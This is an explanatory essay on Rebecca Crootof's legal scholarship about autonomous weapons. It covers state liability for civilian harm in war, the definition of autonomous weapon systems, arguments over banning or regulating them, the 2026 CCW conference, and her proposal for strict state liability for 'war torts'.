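# Rebecca Crootof on autonomous weapons and state liability for "war torts"

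## Who answers for civilian deaths in war under present law

Rebecca Crootof is a law professor at the University of Richmond who works on technology law, international law and torts. She holds a JD (the American professional law degree) and a PhD in law, both from Yale. In 2024 she became the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal implications at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US defence department's research agency. Four of the publications listed on her University of Richmond School of Law page are most relevant here. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) deals with autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own. *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) proposes that states pay for the serious unintended harm these weapons do. *War Torts* (2022) extends the proposal to civilian harm in war generally, and *Implementing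 War Torts* (2023) works out how to design a scheme to carry it out.

Crootof's later articles rest on a complaint about existing law. In 2022 she wrote that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap" because nobody answers for lawful acts that unintentionally kill civilians, though individuals and states answer for unlawful ones. Judging that complaint requires knowing what the law allows an attacker to do, when a soldier commits a crime, and when a state must pay compensation.

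### What an attacker may lawfully do

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how states and armed groups fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. It does not forbid all killing of civilians. Hathaway and Khan explain in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) that the rule of distinction requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and forbids them to target civilians intentionally or attack indiscriminately. Civilians near a military target have weaker protection under the rule of proportionality, which allows an attack if the expected civilian loss is not excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity*, Arai-Takahashi finds this rule both in Articles 51 and 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in customary law, which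 binds even states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

A commander may destroy an important enough ammunition depot even if she expects the blast to kill three civilians in the house next door, but she may not attack a lone sentry if she expects to kill thirty. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", and the standard changes over time. Crootof observed in 2016 that armies' tolerance for collateral damage had narrowed dramatically as weapons grew more accurate. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, Sari describes the rule as an absolute ceiling on the incidental harm that an attack may be expected to cause, so the number of people killed does not by itself settle whether the attack was lawful.

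Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying that the target is military, and states must review each new weapon before fielding it. Both duties are limited. In *The Case for War Torts* (2022), a short essay for the website Lawfare, Crootof points out that the weapons review covers only whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, and sets no safety standard. She also quotes the US military's law of war manual, under which "mere poor military judgment", including a mistaken strike that kills civilians, does not in itself violate the duty to take precautions.

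### When a soldier becomes a criminal

A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which an individual is criminally liable. The accused must normally also have acted wilfully, which lawyers usually take to cover both intention and recklessness. A gunner who shells a street because families live there acts intentionally. One who suspects that families live there, accepts the risk of killing them and fires anyway acts recklessly. One who misreads the map and never suspects that families live there is at most negligent, meaning he failed to take reasonable care.

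Courts set different minimum standards for wilfulness. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians is wilful but a merely negligent one is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said the same for decades. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, the accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Hathaway and Khan conclude that an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one, therefore clears the accused before that court. They attribute this higher standard to the court's role, which is to try only the gravest crimes when states fail to, and they argue that recklessness still suffices under customary law.

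In her 2016 article, Crootof gives a moral and a practical reason for requiring a wilful act. The moral reason is that criminal punishment expresses blame, and she cites the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, for whom "an unwarrantable act without a vicious will is no crime at all". The practical reason is that killing is permitted in war and lethal accidents are routine, so a crime of negligence would turn every commander into a war criminal and make each prosecution look political. The wilfulness rule is still a choice, and Crootof notes that American military law punishes some negligent killings and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow for war crimes through negligence.

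Commanders are also liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime. The required mental state is lower here, closer to gross negligence, but a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

### When a state must pay

International law holds states accountable through the law of state responsibility, not through criminal conviction. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this law in a series of articles in 2001. No treaty contains these articles, but courts and governments treat them as a statement of customary law. They also apply to acts involving artificial intelligence (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Magdalena Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI raises no unique issue in this branch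 of law, even if it complicates the liability of individuals.

A claim has three steps, and in the first the injured party must attribute the conduct to the state. This is easy for regular troops because, under the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. The United States, which never joined the Protocol, makes an exception for soldiers' private acts if it trained and supervised them properly. A state is also responsible for armed groups that act under its direction or control.

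The conduct must also breach an obligation that binds the state. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement that anyone intended the breach. Whether intent matters depends on the particular rule, which causes much of the disagreement over mistaken strikes.

The third step is reparation, which must be full. Restitution restores the situation as it was before the wrong. Compensation is money for damage that restitution cannot undo, and satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology, addresses harm that money cannot repair. Restitution is impossible when a civilian has been killed, so the claim is mostly for money.

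Money that one state pays another for civilian deaths seldom reaches the victims' families. The claim normally belongs to the victim's state, and Crootof notes that governments sign away their nationals' claims in peace treaties or spend what they receive on general rebuilding, with no duty to pass it on. Payments between states are also "few and far between", according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022).

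A criminal conviction does not rule out a claim against the state. Crootof illustrates this in the 2016 article with Henry Wirz, a Confederate captain whom the Union hanged in 1865 over the deaths of prisoners in his camp. If Wirz enjoyed tormenting them, he deserved to be treated as a criminal. If he was doing his best with short rations, the Confederacy should have paid and he should have gone free. If he was cruel and the camp was also short of supplies, both he and the Confederacy should have been held responsible.

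### What a tort is

In domestic law, a driver who runs over a pedestrian may face two proceedings. The prosecutor brings a criminal charge on behalf of the public to punish the driver, and the pedestrian sues for compensation in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's summary of the difference, that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Many acts are torts but not crimes, because a person can owe money for an injury without deserving blame.

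Tort law has two main ways of deciding who bears the cost of an accident. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if the victim shows that the injurer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm even if they took reasonable care. Suppose a quarry's blasting does 100 of damage a year to the neighbours' houses. Heavy mats over the charges would cost 20 and prevent 60 of the damage, while preventing the other 40 would cost 70. On the economic view, reasonable care requires the mats and no more. If the quarry buys them, the neighbours bear the remaining 40 under a negligence rule, but the quarry pays it under strict liability.

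The choice between negligence and strict liability affects conduct as well as fairness. Under a negligence rule, a quarry that meets the standard of care can blast as often as it likes without paying for the damage, even when the blasting is barely worth doing. Under strict liability, it must pay for any damage the blasting causes, which gives it a reason to blast less. This is one reason courts apply strict liability to activities that are lawful but abnormally dangerous.

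State responsibility resembles tort in requiring payment without moral guilt, but unlike tort it requires no payment from a state that has breached no obligation, however many people that state has killed. International law has no developed law of torts, as Crootof remarked in 2016, and national courts rarely help. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes states as having near-blanket immunity from tort claims for wartime losses, and argues that the policy reasons for this immunity do not justify it.

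### Four cases

The rules give the following results on the usual view of the law.

| Case | Who is liable to punishment | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Troops deliberately attack civilians | Those who ordered the attack or took part wilfully, for a war crime | The attacking state |
| 2. Troops break the law, but nobody intended it or knowingly took the risk | Nobody, for a war crime; military discipline is possible | The attacking state |
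| 3. A lawful strike on a military target kills bystanders | Nobody | Nobody |
| 4. Troops strike civilians after a reasonable mistake about who they are | Nobody | Nobody |

In the deliberate attack (case 1), the law is clear, but compensation is hard to collect. The International Criminal Court can order a convicted person to make reparation, though few war criminals have the money. Of the three reparations orders Crootof counted in 2022, only the one against Ahmad al-Mahdi, for destroying shrines in Timbuktu, required individual compensation. He could not pay, so a trust fund financed largely by voluntary contributions had to pay in his place.

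The law is equally clear about the lawful strike (case 3), and Crootof's complaint is strongest here. The three people next to the depot were innocent, their deaths were foreseen, and their families have no claim on anyone. In *Remarks by Brian L. Cox*, Cox (2023) cites Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, a specialist in humanitarian law, who observed that if payment depends on illegality, a civilian whose house was the target of an unlawful attack receives compensation, while an equally needy neighbour who lost a house to permissible collateral damage does not.

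Lawyers disagree much more about the unintended breach (case 2). A targeting team might strike a clinic because a clerk left it off the list of protected sites and nobody made the routine check that would have exposed the omission. If distinction forbids making civilians the *object* of an attack, a team that sincerely took the clinic for a barracks has arguably not done so, and can have breached only the duty of precaution. If distinction forbids attacking people who are in fact civilians, the team's belief is irrelevant and the state is in breach. The duty of precaution is itself in doubt. Dill (2019), in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?*, calls it contestable whether international humanitarian law imposes a duty of care on attackers at all. The American manual's leniency towards poor judgment counts against such a duty. The lawyer William Burke-White took the opposite view after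 a missile from separatist-held Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. He argued that even an accidental strike was a war crime if the missile crew had skipped basic steps to identify the aircraft. Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, thought it was murder under domestic law but not a war crime, because the crew seem to have believed that they were firing at a military transport.

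A similar dispute followed the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges, saying that none of them knew the building was a hospital. Critics replied that recklessness would have been enough for charges. Jens Ohlin, a scholar of criminal law, objected that a commander who accepts collateral damage also knows that civilians will die, so if recklessness counts as intention, every lawful strike of that kind becomes an intentional attack on civilians. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reject his inference. They seem right, because being indifferent to whether a target is a hospital differs from accepting deaths around a target known to be military.

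On the reasonable mistake (case 4), Crootof states the usual view that the law excuses a mistake only if the attacker truly held the belief and a reasonable attacker would have held it too. Similarly, under the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, a strike on civilians reasonably believed to be lawful targets is still an attack, but a lawful one if the attacker fully met the duty to verify. HSE's *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (2020) reproduces the passage. However, the 2001 articles list the circumstances that excuse a state's breach, such as self-defence and necessity, and mistake is not among them. A reasonable mistake can therefore protect the state only if the rule on distinction itself allows for such mistakes, which is the same unsettled question as in the case of the clinic. Hernández Páez writes in *Mistake of Fact in Public International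 Law* (2024) that international lawyers have not yet fully worked out the consequences of such mistakes.

A state's liability thus depends on whether its mistake was careless or reasonable, and the attacker usually holds the evidence. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its combat system labelled the airliner a fighter. Crootof notes that data available to the crew suggested the plane was no threat, which makes the mistake look careless. Iran sued, but no court ruled on the mistake. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting fault. After an American strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, the unit that had called for the bombs also assessed the civilian casualties. Two years later the military acknowledged four dead civilians and declined to classify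 another sixty of the dead as civilians.

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran (Just Security, *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*). Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the attack killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls, and was apparently American. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the US defence department had still issued no official statement in July, and without an account of what the attackers knew and checked, outsiders cannot tell whether the families have a legal claim.

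## Autonomous weapons already exist: the 2015 definition and the case against a ban

The law on mistaken strikes assumes that a person chose the target. Autonomous weapon systems weaken that assumption. In late 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a complete ban on them. In May 2014, delegates from more than eighty states discussed the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols. Supporters and opponents of a ban mostly agreed that the weapons did not exist yet. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) argued that armies already had them and used them lawfully. If so, the main legal argument for a ban fails, and states are unlikely to accept one.

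### The definition

Crootof counts a weapon system as autonomous if it "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" and does so "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". She wrote the definition for treaty drafters, so it depends on whether a human must act before the weapon can use force against a specific target. She left out engineers' measures of autonomy, such as how often a robot must contact its operator or how well it copes with uncertainty, because they could classify two weapons differently even if they work alike in practice.

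The words "capable of" make autonomy depend on what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. Crootof draws an analogy to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a spot a person chooses or find its own way around a room. It is still an autonomous robot if its owner only ever uses the first mode. Similarly, a sentry gun that can fire on its own is an autonomous weapon system even if a soldier approves every shot.

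"Independently" means that no human takes an affirmative step towards the particular target. A person who sends a weapon after enemy radars in general has not selected a target in this sense, nor has a supervisor who could have vetoed the shot but didn't. The target may be a person, an object or computer code, and the weapon need not be lethal.

The phrase about "conclusions" excludes the ordinary landmine, which explodes when something presses on it. Crootof calls such weapons automated. A mine that used the pressure to calculate whether a child or a tank had set it off, and exploded only for the tank, would have autonomous capabilities. She admits that critics could fairly call this line arbitrary, since both mines work without a human once laid. She keeps it because even a little analysis seems to her different from merely reacting to a trigger.

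In this scheme, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone. Systems that meet this test range in autonomy from a ship's gun to a machine that learns in the field. A drone that proposes a target and waits for approval is a semi-autonomous weapon system.

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, is hard to classify. It recommends a response, and an operator has seconds to order it to fire. Read literally, the definition makes it semi-autonomous because a person gives that order. Crootof thinks such a hasty approval may be a formality, particularly as people tend to trust a computer's judgement over their own. She therefore adds that, for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the operator must have enough time to assess the target, its military importance and the likely side effects. Her chart of weapons lists Iron Dome as autonomous. The time requirement is sensible,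 but it makes the definition less clear-cut because how much time is enough depends on the situation. The same machine could be semi-autonomous in a slow engagement and effectively autonomous in a fast one.

### Rival definitions

Crootof considered the US Defense Department's definition the best in existence. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defines autonomous weapons as those that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", including those that a human supervises. She objects to the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that a human has selected. This category includes some homing munitions that lock on after launch. For example, a crew might fire such a missile towards tanks beyond the horizon, and its seeker would switch on in flight, search and home in on one of them.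 Under the directive, the crew counts as having selected the target if their tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the tanks they intended to hit.

Crootof replied that every autonomous weapon will work within limits that humans have set, so such limits cannot distinguish autonomous weapons from others. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner for robot arms control, called the provision "a loophole The Terminator could walk through", because it doesn't limit how sophisticated the seeker may be. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, disagreed, arguing that a human has already chosen what these munitions will hit. Their own definition depends on whether a human decided that the weapon should engage those specific targets, which Crootof thought an improvement on the directive. On either view, whether a given missile counts as autonomous depends on how narrowly the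 crew defined the target.

Crootof finds some other definitions too broad. The philosopher Peter Asaro included any automated system that can start using lethal force without a human's specific and deliberate decision, and Gubrud included any system that operates without further human intervention. Both definitions would put a crude landmine in the same class as the most advanced machine. The British defence ministry's 2011 definition was too narrow. It required a human level of situational understanding, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it had. Nicholas Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that this threshold also fits oddly with the case for a ban. Campaigners want a ban because robots cannot make ethical judgements as humans do, but a robot that reasoned as well as a human presumably could.

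### The weapons in service

Many of Crootof's examples defend ships. The American Phalanx gun detects incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies them, uses their course and speed to determine whether they threaten the ship, and shoots at them. Under the Aegis control system, it has a "casualty" mode, which lets the system fire without the crew on the assumption that they are incapacitated. By her count, the navies of twenty-three American allies used some version of these systems.

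The Israeli Harpy, an offensive weapon, loiters in the air and destroys radar emitters that match its programmed parameters. The person who launches it does not know which radars it will attack. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Russia and China had the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the torpedo then finds its own target. The British Brimstone missile compares radar returns with a stored signature, though Crootof could not establish whether its operators programmed it to seek a specific target or a general type. South Korea had reportedly installed SGR-A1 sentry guns along the demilitarised zone. These could fire without a human, but a human was said to be consulted first.

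### From lawful use to a lawful class

Weapons are unlawful in themselves if they cause needless suffering, if nobody can use them discriminately, or if a treaty bans them. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer then at the US Naval War College, had already argued against Human Rights Watch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is still lawful where there are no civilians. His example was Iraq firing Scud missiles at troops in the empty desert in 1991. Crootof thought he could have made a stronger case by citing autonomous weapons already in service.

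On distinction, she points out that the Harpy detects only radars, so it does not need to recognise civilians. She also suggests that the Korean guns might lawfully fire on their own, because everyone in certain parts of the demilitarised zone can be presumed to be a fighter. This is her least convincing example, because a defector walking south would pass through the same area. She adds that a weapon that targets people must also tell active soldiers from wounded ones, who are often found together. This is a better argument for a ban than the one its supporters were using, but it applies only to weapons aimed at people.

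Crootof's answer on proportionality depends on how long the weapon operates. A commander can weigh the expected civilian harm of one attack before the weapon carries it out. The commander can also do this for a range of possible attacks if the area is limited and the weapon will act soon after launch, as the Harpy does, but not for a machine that will spend weeks in unfamiliar places. Schmitt had suggested programming such a machine with conservative limits and having it refer difficult cases to a human. Crootof allowed that this might work one day but concluded that in 2015 nobody could lawfully send an autonomous weapon system on an extended mission or into unknown surroundings.

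Crootof answered the remaining objections more briefly. Under the Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 First Additional Protocol but is older, people in cases that treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners cited a survey in which 68 per cent of Americans with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Crootof replied that lawyers normally use the clause only to support other arguments, that respondents could have taken the survey question to mean weapons under no restraint at all, and that nobody had invoked the clause against autonomous weapons already in use. On accountability, she argued that the lawfulness of a weapon has never depended on whether a court can punish someone for its effects. She thought Asaro's principle that humans may not delegate the decision to kill was a moral claim.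 No treaty contains it, and armies had long used mines that violate it.

Crootof's inference is valid, since one lawful use is enough to show that a class of weapons is not unlawful in itself. But she defined the class very broadly. It includes a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, and it would include a drone that hunted people through a city for a week. The gun's legality is no evidence that the drone is legal. States already make this kind of distinction among lasers. Armies may use them to dazzle drivers at a checkpoint, but a 1995 CCW protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently.

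Some of the evidence is also weaker than the conclusion requires. Crootof classifies weapons by what they can do but infers their legality from how armies use them. Several of her examples seem to run only with a human approving each shot, so their record supports the legality of semi-autonomous use. The Harpy and the torpedo mine are better evidence, though they attack radars and ships. She also relies on the absence of criticism, but other states may be silent because they think a practice is lawful or because they don't know about it. By her own account, outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon is in.

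Human Rights Watch could reply that it never meant these weapons. *Losing Humanity* classed many of them as "automatic", following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who reserved "autonomous" for robots that work in unstructured surroundings. Crootof rejected his test because it makes a weapon's classification depend on where someone puts it. Her criticism doesn't affect the campaigners' practical argument that a few lawful uses in deserts or border zones should not legitimise the weapons, because armies that own them will be tempted to use them elsewhere and reluctant to give them up. Crootof called this a policy answer to a legal question. She was right, but states may ban a lawful weapon for policy reasons, and she agreed that the moral, strategic and policy arguments were the campaigners' strongest.

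Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a narrower treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and would limit what the rest could target, where they could be used and for how long. The Harpy and the ship defences could remain in service under such a treaty, so their lawful use is not an argument against it.

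### Why a ban looked unlikely

To judge whether states would accept and obey a ban, Crootof looked at earlier attempts to prohibit weapons, from a papal ban on crossbows in 1096 to the treaty on cluster munitions. She identified eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed.

| Trait | Historical evidence | Autonomous weapon systems in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | Campaigners say this of nearly every weapon, so it changes little | Neutral: a robot's bullet wounds no worse than a soldier's |
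| The weapon is inherently indiscriminate | Nuclear weapons remain despite wide agreement that they are | Neutral: armies can aim some of these weapons and control their effects |
| The weapon is ineffective | Major powers renounced bombing from balloons in 1899, but several refused to renew the ban after the aeroplane appeared | Against: some react faster than any human |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Temporarily blinding lasers can replace permanently blinding ones | Against: many have no substitute |
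| The ban is clear and narrow | The chemical weapons treaty lists the agents it covers | Against: future uses are unknown and breaches hard to detect |
| Related rules already exist | A treaty regulating landmines preceded the ban on them | Neutral: no directly relevant rules |
| The public and civil society are engaged | Campaigners helped to win the landmine and cluster munition treaties | In favour |
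| Enough states are committed | A ban achieves little if the states that make the weapon stay out | Against: few states wanted a ban and Britain opposed one |

Of the traits Crootof considered, only the campaign for a ban counted in its favour. She did not weight the traits, and about nine cases are too few to test them, but later events fit her emphasis on military usefulness. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. In 2017 a majority of states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

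The fifth trait also brings back the problem of definition. States will sign a ban that covers only machines with human-level reasoning without changing what they do. If the ban covers everything that can select and engage a target, they will refuse to give up their ship defences. Exceptions for defensive weapons would win more signatures, but would also allow the research that many campaigners want to stop.

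### New rules or existing law

Crootof wanted binding regulation instead of a ban. She preferred a framework convention, a treaty that settles definitions and principles and leaves the contested questions to later protocols, which states can join or amend separately. One protocol might require a weapon to check in with its operator at intervals and shut down without renewed consent. Others might restrict weapons to non-human targets, require them to stay in one place, or keep them out of cities. She conceded that the convention itself would have little force and might only put off the hard decisions. Professional codes and manuals by groups of experts could give guidance in the meantime.

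Other lawyers thought no new treaty was necessary. Schmitt and Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that existing law was flexible enough to govern the weapons and that a ban was premature. Crootof accepted that the law of armed conflict already applied, but she worried about leaving the rules to develop on their own. International law develops from what states do, so if nobody makes rules deliberately, the first armies to use a weapon will in effect set the standard for everyone.

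Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, debated the question with Crootof at Yale. In his later reply, *Autonomous weapons and the law*, Dunlap (2018) objected that rules for a particular technology capture it at a "snapshot" in time and can be counterproductive as science advances. He preferred to insist on strict compliance with the existing law of war, and noted that Crootof was not asking anyone to abandon it. Her framework convention partly meets his objection, since states could amend a protocol without reopening the whole treaty. But weapons change faster than treaties, and states would still have to agree on the amendment.

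Crootof developed her side of this dispute in two later articles. By 2016 many states had endorsed "meaningful human control" as the standard for autonomous weapons. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, she argued that the phrase was popular because it was vague. She proposed that any definition should include, at a minimum, existing humanitarian rules such as distinction and proportionality, so that the new phrase could not weaken them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) considered whether lawyers could simply extend the rules for something familiar. Treating the systems as ordinary weapons understates their independence, while treating them as combatants, child soldiers or animals used in war overstates it. She concluded that analogy cannot fill every gap and that some new law is necessary.

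### The CCW conference of November 2026

The CCW states held a review conference in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

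Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon, a draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and develop further rules where appropriate. This resembled Crootof's 2015 idea, but the delegates seemed unsure what it meant, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. At about two in the morning, the draft provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. A group of government experts will report in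 2028.

Stanciuc writes that, according to EU diplomats, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Crootof's 2015 survey lists all six, and Russia, as makers or users of weapons she considered autonomous. That fits her prediction that states will not give up useful weapons they already have, although many other states on her list own ship defences of the same kind. But the regulation she had thought more attainable than a ban met the same veto, because the objectors opposed binding rules of any sort.

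ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Crootof mentioned that route in 2015, citing the landmine and cluster munition treaties. An independent treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined or its rules became customary law.

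## The 2016 proposal: states pay for what their autonomous weapons do

Crootof opens *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* with a case in which a navy sends out an armed sea robot to patrol a preset area and torpedo anything it identifies as an enemy warship. The robot mistakes a cruise ship for a warship and sinks it, killing everyone aboard. Crootof had already concluded that states would not give up autonomous weapons, so she wanted a rule that would let them keep the weapons but hold them responsible for the results. Under her proposal, the state that fielded the robot pays, whether or not anyone was careless. She calls the sinking a war tort, which in the 2016 article means a serious violation of international humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility.

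### Why accidents will happen

Crootof's argument depends on cases in which an autonomous weapon does something terrible and no human is to blame, which she thinks are certain to occur. Teams of programmers write the millions of lines of code in a modern weapon, and no one programmer knows the whole program. If the weapon uses neural networks, even its designers may be unable to explain afterwards why it acted as it did. And no one can test it in every situation it might meet.

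Malfunctions add to the risk. Programs contain bugs, and parts that work well alone can interact badly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading orders reacting to one another helped cut the value of American shares by trillions of dollars in about half an hour. People also misread machines. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. The alarm was silent while the stall was at its worst and sounded whenever the pilot began to correct it, so he thought the correction was a mistake.

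Crootof also relies on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have accidents. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects the others. Nuclear power and space flight have had disasters despite close attention to safety. Armies work with worse information and less time, against an enemy who is trying to make their systems fail. The enemy may also hack or trick the weapon, though Crootof treats this as a different kind of unpredictability.

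The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, but there are real examples. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which human errors combined with errors by the American Patriot air defence system. In one, the system misidentified a British aircraft as a missile and the operator accepted the classification. In the other, the crew responded to a false radar track by making the battery ready while it was in automatic mode, and the battery shot down an American F-18.

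### Why nobody is guilty

Criminal law already covers the easy cases. A programmer who builds the robot to hunt passenger ships commits a war crime, as does an officer who recklessly sends a robot that cannot tell targets apart into crowded waters. Crootof addresses a harder case, in which the robot passed its tests and the officer chose a sensible patrol area, but the robot still sank the cruise ship.

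The robot has no intentions, and punishing it would be pointless. The officer who launched it is liable only if she intended to harm civilians or foresaw that harm was likely. The programmer and the manufacturer are liable only if they wilfully contributed to the harm. A commander can be liable for a subordinate's crime, but a machine has committed no crime. The commander cannot punish it, and it may act too fast for him to stop it. He is also liable only if he had reason to know of the danger, which international judges have taken to mean having information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report calling for a ban, asked whether one robot's mistake would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. Crootof quotes the question and adds that knowing only that robots can act unpredictably cannot be enough, since human soldiers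 can too.

Jens Ohlin, a criminal law scholar, sees more room for prosecution. He compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy, whose head can be guilty of what it does even though the officials below have some discretion. Dickinson objects that commanders will not always have effective control over a complex weapon. She also notes that Ohlin's theory requires at least recklessness, so it would not cover the cruise ship.

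Others would lower the standard for criminal liability. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, suggested that states might need to amend the rules on command responsibility. The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposed holding officials responsible for the weapons they procure. Crootof thinks such schemes would in effect create crimes of negligence. She objects to such crimes in general because they would make criminals of all commanders. She also doubts that states could confine them to autonomous weapons, because it would be hard to justify punishing someone for carelessly launching a robot but not for an equally careless and deadly air strike. And she thinks it unjust to punish anyone for something nobody could predict. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued from a similar premise that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. Crootof concludes instead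 that accountability has to come from outside criminal law.

Crootof's fear for commanders is less convincing if the crime is limited to gross negligence. By her own account, tribunals already hold commanders to something close to that standard, and this has not made them all criminals. But a crime of gross negligence would not cover the cruise ship case either, because nobody there was careless.

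### Fault without guilt

State responsibility could fill the gap, but Crootof thinks war crimes trials have drawn attention away from it. For centuries, with rare exceptions, states answered to other states for violations of the laws of war. After 1945 the Nuremberg judges declared that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Lawyers then spent seventy years building courts to try individuals, while the means of enforcing claims against states hardly developed. People now call almost any outrage in war a war crime, which implies that every serious violation has a wicked person behind it. Crootof wants a separate name for violations in which a state is at fault, even if no individual is guilty.

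Crootof suggests that states may object less to paying than to being branded as criminals. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the losses of the First World War. Germans called it the "War Guilt Clause" and found it humiliating. Crootof thinks they would have found it less so if it had clearly been about liability, as when a driver agrees to pay for a crash.

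Her main example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War. The ship had come under fire from gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz and chased them into Iranian waters. Its new Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as an F-14, and the crew authorised the system to fire. The 290 dead included 66 children. The United States offered the families compensation soon afterwards, but rejected Iranian accusations of a "criminal act" and a "massacre". It later settled Iran's lawsuit for $61.8 million without admitting fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

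The case shows that a state may pay while refusing blame, but it does not show that states would admit fault if the wrong were called a "war tort." The United States admitted no legal or moral fault, and a finding that it had committed a war tort would still have been a finding that it broke the law. The shooting is also a poor example of a machine acting alone, because Aegis was in a semi-autonomous mode and the crew decided to fire.

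### Why states, and why strict liability

Crootof would make states liable rather than individuals because states have the money and decide which weapons to buy, how to design them and where to send them. Attribution is simple because a robot's acts count as those of the state that fielded it, whether lawyers compare the robot to a weapon or to a soldier.

She gives two main reasons for strict liability. The first is that under a negligence rule, the families of the cruise ship's passengers would have to find a careless act by a designer, programmer or officer and show that it caused the sinking, which she considers nearly impossible. Courts have applied strict liability to defective products partly because negligence is hard to prove. The second reason is that these weapons, like blasting in a quarry, are dangerous however carefully a state uses them, and a negligence rule would give a careful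 state no reason to use them less.

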